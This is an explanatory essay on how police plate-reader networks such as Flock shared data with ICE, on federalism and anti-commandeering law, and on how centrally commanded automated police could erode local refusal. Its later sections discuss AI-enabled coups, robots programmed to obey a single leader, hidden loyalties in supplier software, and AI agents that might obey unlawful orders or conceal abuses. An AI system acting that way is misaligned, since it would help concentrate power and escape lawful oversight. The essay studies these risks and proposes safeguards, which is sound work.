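| Private camera owner, such as a shop | Keep its images from the police | Police cameras cover the same roads |
| City or police department | Close its network to outsiders, or cancel the contract | A department it still shares with searches for ICE |
| Vendor | Give federal agencies no access and block certain searches | Local officers search for them and enter a vague reason |
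| State legislature | Forbid sharing, or make police delete records quickly | Officers in other states, whom its law does not bind, search any records still open to them |

Large retailers such as Home Depot and Lowe's share data from their Flock cameras with the police, so a city that cancels its own contract does not remove every Flock camera from its streets.

Federal agencies can also send their own lists to local cameras. Police commonly let Flock compare each passing plate with "hotlists" from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that federal, state and local agencies contribute to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that one of these lists targets immigrants on ICE's behalf (*Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, 2026). A city whose cameras use that list checks every passing car for ICE, even if its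 officers never run a search.

### Searches for ICE and a little-known federal pilot

ICE had no contract with Flock in early 2025, but local officers searched the company's camera network for the agency. The technology news site 404 Media revealed this that May in *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, using a search log from the police in Danville, Illinois. The log listed more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had either run for federal agencies, sometimes as an informal favour, or run for reasons that might have concerned immigration. The searches took place between June 2024 and May 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*. Every search with "immigration" explicitly listed as the reason came after President Trump's inauguration.

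The figure of 4,000 is rough, because it includes some searches for ICE's other investigations and omits searches that did not reach Danville's cameras or for which the officer typed a vaguer reason. Agents could also ask for help easily. In June 2025, agents from ICE's Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) and other agencies emailed police mailing lists asking for Flock searches, and officers from several departments in western Washington ran them.

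Illinois had tried to prevent this with a 2023 law that forbids sharing plate-reader data with police investigating undocumented immigrants or out-of-state abortions, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). In May 2025 reporters discovered that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Illinois's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, began an audit the next month.

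Giannoulias's staff sampled 12 local police agencies and found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, had access to Illinois cameras through a Flock pilot programme. Flock's leaders had not known about the pilot, according to a statement from Giannoulias's office in *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025). Giannoulias called the access illegal but did not say that CBP had been looking for immigrants, according to a news report reposted as MCAC's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* (2025). Flock admitted its compliance controls had been too weak but disputed his reading of the law, Adams reported in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (2025). A week later the auditors found that police in the village of Forest Park had given CBP access to plate readers from a different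 company, Motorola Solutions. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data* reports that Motorola helped the village shut off the access.

Journalists in Colorado had already exposed the pilot that August. Flock first suggested that it involved only a few agreements between CBP and individual police departments. But 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* cites data from three departments showing that CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, roughly the whole network at the time. Senator Ron Wyden disclosed in a letter that HSI, the Secret Service and the Navy's criminal investigators also had access, according to 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*.

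In Washington State, the Border Patrol searched the records of at least 17 local agencies, ten of which had not explicitly authorised it. The UWCHR researchers could not establish how it gained access to those ten. The departments may have turned on national sharing without realising that this included the Border Patrol, or Flock may have given it access without their permission. Some cities could not have noticed the searches. Sedro-Woolley, for example, told the researchers that it had no audit records because it had never run the reports.

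### Why police share plate records

Police have good reasons to search beyond their own city. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students at Brown University in Rhode Island and then a professor in Massachusetts, and police found him dead in New Hampshire. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, count the search for him among the best-known uses of Flock's cameras. The police also credit the cameras with finding missing people. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE* lists human trafficking and child exploitation among the crimes on which local and federal officers work together. A detective who could search only one state's cameras would lose a suspect at the state line or have to telephone the departments on the other side one by one.

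Few of the searches seem to concern immigration. Outside agencies searched Virginia drivers' records more than 7 million times in a year, and reporters identified about 3,000 of those searches, or one in 2,300, as immigration-related, according to the ACLU. That count probably misses some searches logged with vague reasons, but even ten times as many would be a small share of the total. However, an agency looking for particular people does not need many searches, and 3,000 could locate a lot of cars.

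### What Flock, cities and states changed

Flock Safety paused its pilot programs with federal agencies in August 2025. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), the company promised to label every federal customer as such and to keep federal users out of statewide and nationwide searches. Federal sharing is now off unless a customer turns it on, according to the company's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026). These changes restricted direct federal access, but local officers could still run searches on ICE's behalf.

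404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that Florida's wildlife police ran 38 searches in January 2026 with immigration as the stated reason, each covering more than 5,000 networks. The searches appear in a log from Ball State University in Indiana. Governor Ron DeSantis had enrolled nearly 800 of these officers in the 287(g) programme. State police from Texas, Nebraska and Tennessee also ran immigration searches. Flock replied that it blocks such searches where state law forbids cooperation and elsewhere leaves the decision to its customers.

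The wildlife officers work for Florida, so they still receive records from a city that excludes only federal agencies. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told 404 Media that the growth of 287(g) had made the debate over direct federal access "almost moot". A former senior ICE official confirmed in the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* that police were willingly sharing Flock data before 2025, and said the practice had grown as more departments signed contracts with Flock and agreements with ICE.

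In August 2026 Flock announced stricter rules, many of which become compulsory in January 2027. Officers will have to enter a case code for each search, and software will lock out users whose searches look abnormal. Customers will be able to choose which offences outsiders may search for, so a city could allow searches about murder and block those about immigration. The ACLU objects that officers got round an earlier filter by typing "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason. A case code is harder to invent, but the department that runs the search also keeps the case file and may be willing to help ICE.

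Flock is also cutting its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, with exceptions for evidence. Flock estimates that about 90 percent of searches already take place within a week of the data's collection, so this should hinder police little. The change prevents anyone from reconstructing a month of a driver's movements, but an agent needs only a few days of records to learn where a car parks at night.

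Other cities have given up the cameras altogether. Evanston and Oak Park, two Chicago suburbs, ended their contracts soon after the Illinois audit, according to *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out* (Markoff, Tressel and Jones, 2025). DeFlock, a campaign against plate readers, counted more than 50 agencies or local governments that cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off their cameras in the first seven and a half months of 2026. Greeley, Colorado, kept its cameras, but its police will no longer share plate data with agencies in other states, according to DeFlock The USA's *Greeley PD Tightens ALPR Rules, Cuts Out-of-State Data Sharing* (2026). This keeps out the Florida wildlife police, but also out-of-state detectives investigating murders.

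Some states now have their own terms in Flock's contracts. In Connecticut, the company may not share plate data for immigration enforcement, according to Braga's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* (2026). In Congress, Republicans introduced at least two bills to restrict plate readers in July 2026, and in October House Democrats asked ICE how it uses the data, according to DeFlock The USA's *Congress Presses ICE Over Unchecked ALPR Surveillance* (2026).

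Rules for one company have limited value when it has competitors. Stanley (2025), in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, points out that in 2019 ICE was already using a plate database run by Motorola.

### Fusion centres, driving licences and faces

Police shared information across levels of government long before Flock existed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments set up fusion centres, offices where federal, state and local staff combine what they know about terrorism. *Data Federalism* (Fahey, 2022) reports that the centres' work now extends far beyond national security. States and cities run the roughly 80 centres with federal money and some federal staff. In 2012, a Senate subcommittee examined the centres' reports and found that the centres had contributed little against terrorism. A city that forbids its police to help ICE may still have officers in a fusion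 centre whose reports federal analysts can read.

Motor vehicle departments hold the name, address and photograph of nearly every adult who drives. In July 2025 a reporter found that ICE and other federal agencies had searched Washington State's licensing database thousands of times, and that some searches had led to immigration arrests. The state then suspended access for fourteen federal agencies. New York had closed its driver records to immigration agencies in 2019. DHS responded by barring New Yorkers from Global Entry, a programme that speeds travellers through border checks, but reversed the ban within months. The Justice Department sued over the New York law in 2025, and a federal judge dismissed the suit that December.

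In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FBI could get face recognition searches of driver's licence photographs in 21 states.

ICE now has its own way of identifying people in the street. Since 2025 its agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which DHS lists in its public inventory of AI systems. The agent photographs someone's face, and the app searches for a match among pictures the federal government already holds, including those CBP takes of travellers. According to an internal privacy document that 404 Media published, people have no chance to decline, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. The app can supply a name that agents might once have needed from a local patrol officer. Local police play no part in the process, so they cannot impede it by withholding information.

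### Whether states may keep secrets

Most of these exchanges began because someone agreed to them or was careless. If states withdrew, the federal government could try to order them to hand over their records. As Schwartz (2026) points out in *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0*, *Printz* left open whether it may do so, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

Lower courts have nearly always ruled for the federal government. In his 2012 review of their decisions, *Can the States Keep Secrets from the Federal Government?*, law professor Robert Mikos explains that federal officials can demand state records through a statute that requires reports or through a subpoena from an agency or grand jury. Courts have enforced such demands for tax files, medical board complaints and juvenile records. In 2011 a judge held that Michigan's confidentiality law could not stop the Drug Enforcement Administration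 from obtaining records of the state's medical marijuana patients.

The judges gave two main reasons. Some relied on a brief passage in Justice Scalia's *Printz* opinion to hold that supplying information is different from administering a federal programme. Others thought the burden was trivial because the state already had the records.

Mikos rejects both. Most of what police do is gather and report information, so he sees no basis for treating those tasks differently from their other work. He adds that the sheriffs in *Printz* won even though they had only been told to search databases. The burden also goes beyond making a copy. People withhold information from a state that cannot keep it confidential, and they blame state officials when federal agents use what they disclosed. A state can avoid this only by collecting less, which makes its own laws harder to enforce. Maine dropped compulsory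 registration for medical marijuana patients partly for this reason.

The federal government can fairly answer that in some investigations only the state has the information. Mikos partly accepts this, since he would make exceptions for grand juries and cases of necessity. Prosecutors investigating a serious crime could therefore still get a state's plate records under his rule. The rule would have more effect on deportation, which is mostly a civil matter.

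Schwartz also wants to extend the anti-commandeering rule to personal data. One obstacle is *Reno v. Condon* (2000), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law restricting how state agencies release drivers' records. Schwartz answers that the case was about records that stayed with the states, whereas current disputes are about federal agencies using state data for new purposes without the states' agreement.

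His main example is a March 2025 executive order that directed federal agencies to secure "unfettered access to comprehensive data from all State programs that receive Federal funding". The health department also gave DHS information that states had supplied to run Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In December 2025 a judge barred the department from sharing patients' medical details but allowed it to share basic biographical, contact and location information. An agency that wants to find people would value the addresses most. States did better in February 2026, when a court stopped the agriculture department from withholding food-aid funding from states that refused to supply recipients' data.

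A Supreme Court victory for Mikos's argument would not have prevented the Flock searches, because nobody had ordered a state to do anything. It might not block a future federal order for the plate records either, because the anti-commandeering rule protects states and their officers, and the records are on a private company's servers. Federal agents could send the company a subpoena, and its customers would then have to argue that the records belong to them.

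### Sharing data multiplies power

Fahey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks data changes how federalism works. A state that lends the federal government ten officers has ten fewer for its own work, but a state that shares a database can still use it. She calls federalism here "a power multiplier rather than a power divider". Sharing data also makes it harder to stop cooperating later. Atlanta could withdraw its officers from federal task forces in 2019, but a city cannot take back records that another agency has copied.

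Fahey also shows that legislatures have had little involvement in these systems. Officials at different levels of government usually set them up by agreement, often out of public view, and create joint bodies to run them. She would extend the rules against commandeering and financial coercion to data.

In 2026 Fahey developed the argument with the computer scientist Castro Fernandez in *The Structural Law of Data*. They count data among the government's "instruments of power", along with money, land and arms, and find that the Constitution controls money much more tightly than data. Officials may not spend until Congress appropriates the funds, but they may generally collect and use data unless a law stops them. Elected politicians allocate the budget, while specialists inside agencies decide what happens to data. Governments also have only tentative ways of measuring the data they hold,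 whereas accountants can track money in standard units. Fahey and Castro Fernandez propose a form of data accounting, along with controls on how data moves, some of them built into the software.

They write mainly about the federal government, but city governments have the same gap. A council that votes on the price of plate readers may never vote on who can search their data.

### Logs, deletion and the federal AI framework

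Flock's search logs are the closest thing cities have to such accounts, and most of what the public knows about the 2025 searches comes from them. But the logs are becoming less useful, as 404 Media reports that Flock has made the entries vaguer and that authorities have warned police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searching. A state could require specific reasons and publish them, as Illinois does with requests from immigration agents. This would help residents most in states whose officials want to enforce the rules.

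Deleting plate records depends less on other people's honesty. New Hampshire's police must erase a record within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle. Once it is erased, it can't be obtained through a subpoena, a vendor error or an officer in Florida willing to share it. But detectives investigating a murder also can't check which cars were nearby. Deletion doesn't prevent hotlist matches, because plates are compared as cars go by, so a state that wants to keep ICE out has to control which lists its cameras use.

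The Trump administration has not so far proposed to take these choices away from the states. An executive order of December 2025 called for overriding many state laws on artificial intelligence, but the policy framework of March 2026 would preserve requirements for "a state's own use of AI, whether through procurement or services they provide", and gives law enforcement as an example. Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concludes that states may keep regulating their police's plate readers. The framework consists of non-binding recommendations to Congress (Crossan, Franco and Serafino 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*), so Congress could still decide otherwise. The exception also covers only a state's use of its own systems. It would not let a state stop ICE from photographing faces in its streets, and it may not protect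 a state law about cameras in a shop's car park.

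## What centrally commanded automated police would change

ICE's face recognition app already works without help from local police, and automated policing would make the same true of other police work. Automated policing means using software, drones or robots, with few human officers, to identify and track people, make decisions and use physical force. If the national executive commanded enough of these systems, it might no longer need the help that cities and states can withhold.

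A national executive usually relies on local police for staff, knowledge of who people are and where they live, custody and public acceptance. Automation could replace the staff and supply the knowledge, and perhaps the custody. If local officials then refused to cooperate, they would hinder the executive less, and it would have less reason to bargain with them. This change would not require a new law or an unlawful order.

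### Whether refusal works now

The argument assumes that refusal works, and scholars disagree about that. In *Right at Home*, Gardner (2022) writes that over two decades state and local governments "crippled" the federal war on marijuana and several attempts to enforce immigration law through local police. Marijuana is the clearer success because state and local police had always made nearly all marijuana arrests. When states legalised the drug, the federal ban stayed in force, but hardly anyone enforced it against ordinary users.

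Lee (2026), in *Data Sanctuaries*, starts from the opposite view and asks why sanctuary states and cities are "largely failing" to protect immigrants. Lee attributes this partly to states' increased dependence on federal money, but more to a change in what the federal government wants from them. In the 1850s, Massachusetts withheld constables and jail cells. Today the federal government mainly wants information, which it can copy in seconds, sometimes without the state's knowledge.

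The arrest figures support each view only in part. ICE made about one-twentieth as many jail arrests per resident in Illinois as in Texas, so the Illinois rules did not fail. But total arrests in Massachusetts were above the national average, so refusal did not severely limit enforcement there. Lee's explanation also leaves out the need for agents. If data had been enough, DHS would not have needed to send thousands of people to Minneapolis. Refusal still makes enforcement more expensive, and most of the extra expense is human labour. The effect of automation therefore depends on how much of that labour machines can do.

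### Police robots and drones, and who owns them

American police use robots mostly for surveillance. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, describes two robot dogs in New York with cameras, infrared sensors and an arm that can open doors. Police in Los Angeles, Honolulu, Miami, Houston and several other places have used the same kind. New York also tried a 400-pound, cone-shaped patrol robot with 16 microphones and a 360-degree camera. About a dozen other departments were using that model by May 2025.

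Drones are more useful in everyday police work. Since 2018 police in Chula Vista, California, have launched them from rooftops in response to emergency calls. A remote pilot can often see what is happening before a patrol car arrives. Many departments have copied the program, and the Federal Aviation Administration made approvals easier in 2025.

The machines on Tokson's American list do not arrest anyone. In 2016 Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had killed five officers, but a human operator controlled the robot. San Francisco's elected supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots this way in extreme cases, then reversed the decision within days after protests. Chinese police have gone further. Tokson describes patrol robots there that recognise a wanted person's face and follow the person until officers arrive, and others that knock suspects over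 or fire a net.

Cities and states own most of the police robots and drones in the United States. The main federal exceptions are at the border, where the Department of Homeland Security has announced plans for four-legged patrol robots and already flies large Predator drones. In June 2025, it flew Predators over the immigration protests in Los Angeles.

A city that owns its police drones has less independence in the air than on the ground, because federal law governs the airspace. In October 2025, during the immigration operation in Chicago, the Federal Aviation Administration barred most drone flights over much of the area for nearly two weeks. A mayor can refuse to lend the city's drones to ICE, but a federal agency can restrict where those drones fly, and the mayor can't restrict where federal drones fly.

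### A staffing estimate

DHS had roughly 3,000 agents in Minneapolis and St Paul at the height of its operation, in a metropolitan area of about 3.7 million people, or one agent for every 1,230 residents. The same ratio across a country of 340 million would take about 276,000 agents, more than twice the 133,798 officers that all reporting federal agencies employed in 2023.

If machines let one officer do the work of five, the number of officers needed falls to about 55,000. ICE and Customs and Border Protection together had slightly more than that in 2023, although most of those at Customs and Border Protection work at ports and along the border.

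The government would not need a surge everywhere, because many counties hand people over willingly. By October 2025 the Justice Department had sued over limits on cooperation in seven states, with about 100 million residents in total. The table applies the Minneapolis ratio to the whole country and to those seven states.

| Work done per officer, compared with Minneapolis | Officers needed, whole country | Officers needed, seven states |
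|---|---|---|
| The same | 276,000 | 81,000 |
| Twice as much | 138,000 | 41,000 |
| Five times as much | 55,000 | 16,000 |
| Ten times as much | 28,000 | 8,000 |

If policing needed only a fifth as many officers, the 22,000 officers and agents that DHS says ICE now has could cover all seven states at once. Without any reduction, covering those states would take more than half of all federal officers.

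To save four-fifths of the labour, machines would have to do much of the physical work as well as the searching. If agents spend half their time finding people and the other half arresting, transporting and guarding them or holding back crowds, software that found everyone instantly would only halve the number of agents needed. That would leave 138,000, still more than the whole federal force of 2023.

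*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that twenty people using Project Maven, a military programme that analyses video, now do what once took 2,000. That hundredfold reduction in staff does not carry over to policing as a whole, because Maven's users look at images and someone else has to act on what they find. If it did, fewer than 2,800 agents could repeat the Minneapolis operation across the country.

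Robots might eventually do the physical part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. At $18 an hour, a robot would cost $432 for 24 hours, less than the $600 assumed earlier for one agent's working day in Minneapolis. The report says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Subduing a frightened person without injury is one of the harder tasks.

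The estimate is crude in other ways. Using the average of 2,000 agents in Minneapolis instead of the peak of 3,000 lowers the national figure to 184,000. Including lawyers, detention guards and technicians to maintain the machines would raise it. The Minneapolis operation was also unusually intense. A national operation with the same number of arrests per resident would have made about 370,000 arrests in nine weeks, more than three times ICE's record pace of July 2026. A government that accepted fewer arrests would need fewer agents, whether or not it used machines.

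### Finding people without the local police

Automation has advanced furthest in supplying information. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, describes several ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. One, "perfect enforcement", bears directly on local refusal to cooperate. He imagines a president ordering DHS to build one system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each person for ICE officers to carry out.

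Rozenshtein thinks existing constitutional law might permit this. Courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, because agencies have too few people to pursue every violation. If software removed that shortage, a president could argue that full enforcement was faithful execution of the laws, and perhaps even a duty. A system that treated every violation alike might also satisfy the guarantee of equal protection better than human officers do. The result could be much harsher than Congress intended, since legislators set severe penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook most minor cases.

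Forethought also notes that governments leave some legal powers partly unused because they lack the people to exercise them. A city that closes its jail to ICE is counting on ICE having too few people to use its powers fully.

Still, ICE could not quickly arrest everyone on a complete list. If the list held ten million names, arresting them all would take more than sixteen years at the record pace of 51,000 a month. Until the agency had far more staff or machines, the list would mainly change whom it arrested. Officials could choose people by neighbourhood, nationality or political activity. Tokson warns that constant surveillance would also let officials choose their targets, because it would give police grounds to arrest almost anyone for something minor, such as jaywalking.

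Software also makes mistakes that a local officer might catch. Rozenshtein puts the accuracy of the best facial recognition above 99.9 percent, but an error rate of one in a thousand would still produce 10,000 errors in ten million scans. Tokson notes that systems in the United States have been less accurate for women and for Black, East Asian and American Indian people, and that police have arrested people the software misidentified.

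The federal government has a lasting advantage in analysing records. As Lee explains, one state's records may be of little use to another state, but a federal agency can combine the records of all fifty and train its software on them. Rozenshtein expected AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030, and it was already doing so in 2026. Software for analysing records may also improve faster than he assumed, though robots may improve more slowly than the software.

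### Custody with and without a jail

Even if machines can find or catch someone, agents still need a secure place to hold that person. Without one, a deputy marshal lost Shadrach Minkins from a Boston courthouse. ICE can use federal buildings, military bases and private prisons, and it has the money to rent or build more. Automation would replace some guards, but a detention centre also needs land, power, water, doctors and roads. A state can refuse to lend its own buildings, and a town can make it harder to open a private detention centre, but a determined federal government can usually build on its own land.

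Courts are another limit. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, which can hire more of them or give them software to speed up their work, but criminal charges need a jury of local people. Faster arrests would not have prevented the many protest cases in Minnesota from failing.

The national executive may need fewer jail cells if it can punish or control people without arresting them. In 2025 ICE was tracking well over 100,000 people with phone apps and ankle or wrist devices instead of detaining them. That April the Social Security Administration entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in its file of dead people, which made it hard for them to work legally or use a bank. Officials did this through a database, without needing help that a sheriff could refuse. In Xinjiang, a region of western China, cameras at digital checkpoints recognise members of the Uyghur minority and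 record when they reach the edge of their neighbourhood.

Penalties of this kind are the strongest reason to think automation could provide custody, or at least a substitute for it. They work best against people who need bank accounts, licences and legal jobs. Someone who lives with relatives and is paid in cash would be harder to reach, and officials would still have to arrest that person to deport them.

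### Acceptance and obedience

Machines seem least able to supply public acceptance. Residents who trust a familiar patrol officer are unlikely to trust a federal drone in the same way, and San Francisco's reversal on armed robots suggests that even locally owned robots can frighten people. The Minneapolis operation ended after bystanders filmed two killings and the White House lost public support. Giving the agents better software would not have changed what those videos showed.

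A government may need less acceptance, however, if fewer people can refuse its orders. Tokson gives an example from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. Staff barricaded the doors, and the soldiers did not fire. When a party spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, he backed away, whereas a robot would not have hesitated. Tokson adds that early evidence links AI surveillance to fewer protesters, so a government might also meet less resistance to begin with.

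Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the extreme case, in which one person or a small group seizes a whole country. They note that even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to a single leader. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that current law might allow the military to program robots to obey only the president. He also thought a coup could succeed with a tenth of the forces if the rest did nothing. Severing's 90,000 police officers in Prussia likewise did nothing in 1932.

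*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on a coup. It argues that governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that automated its security apparatus would depend less on its citizens' cooperation, even if no leader intended this.

Part of the restraint on American soldiers seems to come from habit more than from the threat of punishment. CNAS (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls criminal enforcement of the Posse Comitatus Act an insufficient check. It also describes a small pilot survey in which nearly 70 percent of participants agreed that the president may not use the military as a domestic police force. That belief is stricter than the law, which has large exceptions. The sample was too small to prove much, but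 if officers do hold this belief, it restrains a president only as long as officers are the ones who carry out the orders.

Automation would also make a takeover easier. Papen had to replace officials across Prussia and hope that the police would obey. Eisenhower doubted that the Arkansas Guard would obey him. A leader who seized the passwords to an automated force would not need to persuade or replace its officers. Automation could therefore weaken local control even where the regions own all the machines.

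### A gap in the research

Most of this work examines other checks on a president. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter set out a research agenda, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, on how AI could strengthen the executive branch. They fear that AI agents would obey unlawful orders, keep secret abuses that a human employee might have leaked, and act too quickly for judges to intervene. Their questions concern citizens, Congress, the courts and watchdogs inside the executive. They mention states as a possible danger, asking whether citizens need better protection from "state misuse of AI".

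The coup report also calls for many independent groups to oversee AI, including legislators of every party, auditors, journalists and allied governments. It does not suggest giving that role to states or their police. Rozenshtein defends the friction that independent-minded federal officials create. *Federalism & Algorithms* does cover states, but it is mainly about how they and the federal government divide the regulation of AI.

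Lee comes closest to addressing local refusal, since he compares the personal liberty laws with today's sanctuary rules and argues that data has changed what a state can withhold. But he writes about records and says little about machines that could patrol a street or make an arrest. Tokson discusses both such machines and local police, whom he treats mainly as a possible source of tyranny.

Remedies inside the federal government can all fail at once. If one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress, it can weaken inspectors general, confirm sympathetic judges and decline to hold hearings. Governors from the other party do not depend on it for their jobs, and they command police officers. Whether that remains a check in a country with automated police depends on what those officers can do without federal machines, and on who controls the officers' own machines.

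### When cities own the machines

Automation could make it easier for a city to refuse to cooperate with the federal government, because the city would need less federal help. A small department that can search its own video and cover its streets with drones has less need for federal task forces, grants and laboratories. Missouri's police opposed the state's gun sanctuary bill partly because they valued federal help.

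Machines might also carry out a city's refusal to share information with ICE more reliably than human officers, some of whom pass it on anyway. A city could build its software so that nobody could release a record without a judge's warrant and every attempt went into a public log.

But most cities will buy their systems from a few companies. Flock gave federal agencies access that its leaders said they had not known about. A supplier can also change how a machine behaves with a software update. The coup report recommends that the military buy from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty or security flaw in one product would not affect every machine. Fifty states buying separately would get this protection without planning it, but only if they chose different suppliers. If most police forces ran the same software, anyone who gained control of it could command all of them, even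 if each force still had its own sheriff or chief.

Cities may misuse automated police too, so dividing a system among thousands of police forces does not make it safe for the people under surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including Flock's cameras, Britain's facial recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform used in Xinjiang. It finds that fragmented systems can also serve authoritarian practices, because responsibility is so widely spread that nobody has to answer for abuses.

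Tokson warns more directly about local officials. A sheriff with an automated force would need few human allies and would have fewer deputies who might report wrongdoing. With such a force, Sheriff Jim Clark would not have needed to recruit a posse in Selma. New voters eventually removed him from office, but if he could have tracked every opponent, he might have made registering to vote much more dangerous.

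### The case for cheaper national enforcement

The anti-commandeering rule has never prevented the federal government from doing its own work. *ICE and the Tenth Amendment*, an article in a student-run law review, explains why the rule was a poor fit for ICE's operation in Minnesota. If policing were automated, states would keep their right to refuse to help, but they would lose some of the leverage that comes from being hard to replace.

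Supporters of a national policy could reasonably welcome this. They might argue that a shortage of officers is a poor reason to leave a national law unenforced in Chicago. Justice O'Connor wanted voters to know which government to blame for an unpopular policy, and federal markings on the machines would make that clear.

Cheaper federal enforcement could also protect people whom local police abandon. President Eisenhower could not have sent paratroopers to every segregated school, but with drones and cameras the government might at least have recorded and prosecuted people who threatened pupils. A family whose sheriff ignored its calls could have asked for federal help and received it within minutes.

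If software made enforcement nearly free, a majority would no longer have to want a policy enough to pay for enforcing it. A president could pursue a policy that few people cared about, or one that a narrow majority supported for only a few months. A president could also protect schoolchildren just as cheaply, so the result would depend heavily on who was president. Local refusal is a crude safeguard, but it does not depend on the president's good intentions.

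### State ownership and control of the keys

A state that wants to keep the power to refuse federal orders could start by requiring its police to own their automated machines outright, store their records on servers in the state, and keep the credentials needed to give the machines orders or install software. It could also require two officials from different offices to approve any transfer of control. The Policing Project points out that federal AI policy so far leaves room for such rules.

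A president who federalized the National Guard could take control of any automated equipment it held. A governor who worries about federal control should therefore keep the machines with the state police, even if the Guard could run them more cheaply.

Lee recommends keeping records under local control and, where possible, not collecting them. Not collecting them can cost a state money. Washington State barred its police from collecting immigration information, which made its jails ineligible for a federal programme that reimburses the cost of holding some immigrants who have committed crimes. The state later made up the counties' losses. Alameda County, California, received more than $1 million from the same programme even though its sheriff had announced a policy of no contact with ICE. A county that wants to refuse cooperation consistently has to check its grant applications as well as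 its jail rules.

These measures protect a state from losing its own equipment and records, but they do nothing about federal machines. A state that banned federal drones or demanded the keys to them would probably lose in court, for the same reason that Virginia lost its case over masks for federal agents.

### Limits on federal machines at home

Only Congress or the courts can reliably restrict what federal machines do inside the country. Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on citizens on US soil, so that only human soldiers could be used to put down an uprising. It also suggests dividing command of the machines among many officers or requiring several people to approve an order, and adding an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Forethought's later paper *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds geofencing, which prevents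 a machine from working outside a set area. According to the paper, only a Defense Department directive now governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

Restricting only the military would leave much of the problem unsolved. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover civilian agencies, so ICE and the Border Patrol could deploy robots without involving soldiers. Congress would have to limit any federal machine that can restrain or injure a person, whichever department owns it.

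Tokson argues that courts should use the Fourth Amendment to restrict police robots. Officers may use deadly force to protect their own lives, but a robot has no life to protect, so he thinks courts should never let it kill in self-defence. In most cases, a human should decide whether it may use deadly force to protect someone else. His full article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2025), also proposes that judges consider whether civilians have real oversight of the machines. A city can set up a civilian board to oversee its own police, but it has no authority to do so for ICE.

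States could be given a role by including the governor's consent among the approvals that federal machines need before using force in a state. Under that rule, Eisenhower could not have protected the pupils at Little Rock, because Governor Faubus would have refused. Germany's constitution offers a better model, because it lets the state governments collectively end a federal takeover but gives no single state a veto. An American version might let a majority of governors switch off a federal deployment. A single governor could not then shield local abuses, but a president whose party held most governorships would face little resistance.

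Congress would have to pass any such limit, and the president could veto it. Rozenshtein sees the same obstacle to his proposal to require congressional approval before the executive branch deploys powerful AI systems. The defence and intelligence bills are the most promising route, since Congress has to pass them every year.

### Machines that follow the law

Developers would train law-following AI to obey the law and refuse unlawful orders, including orders from its owner. A robot trained this way would have refused Faubus's order to keep Black pupils out of Central High School. It would also have refused to break into ChongLy Scott Thao's house in St Paul without a warrant.

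It is hard to decide what the law requires when two governments disagree. Forethought considers three ways a machine could do so and finds risks in each. A machine that followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules would give those people enormous power. If it deferred to a committee or a court, that body could in theory use it to seize control. If it interpreted the law for itself, it might act on a loophole nobody had foreseen. Letting machines judge federal law for themselves would also resemble Richard Mack's claim that sheriffs may do so.

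Court orders are the most workable standard for automated police to follow. In Virginia, for instance, a state system that obeyed court orders would have left existing 287(g) agreements alone until the appeals court lifted the order protecting them. O'Keefe and his co-authors ask whether developers could make government AI comply with court orders automatically. Automatic compliance would help only after a court had ruled, and a fast operation could be over by then.

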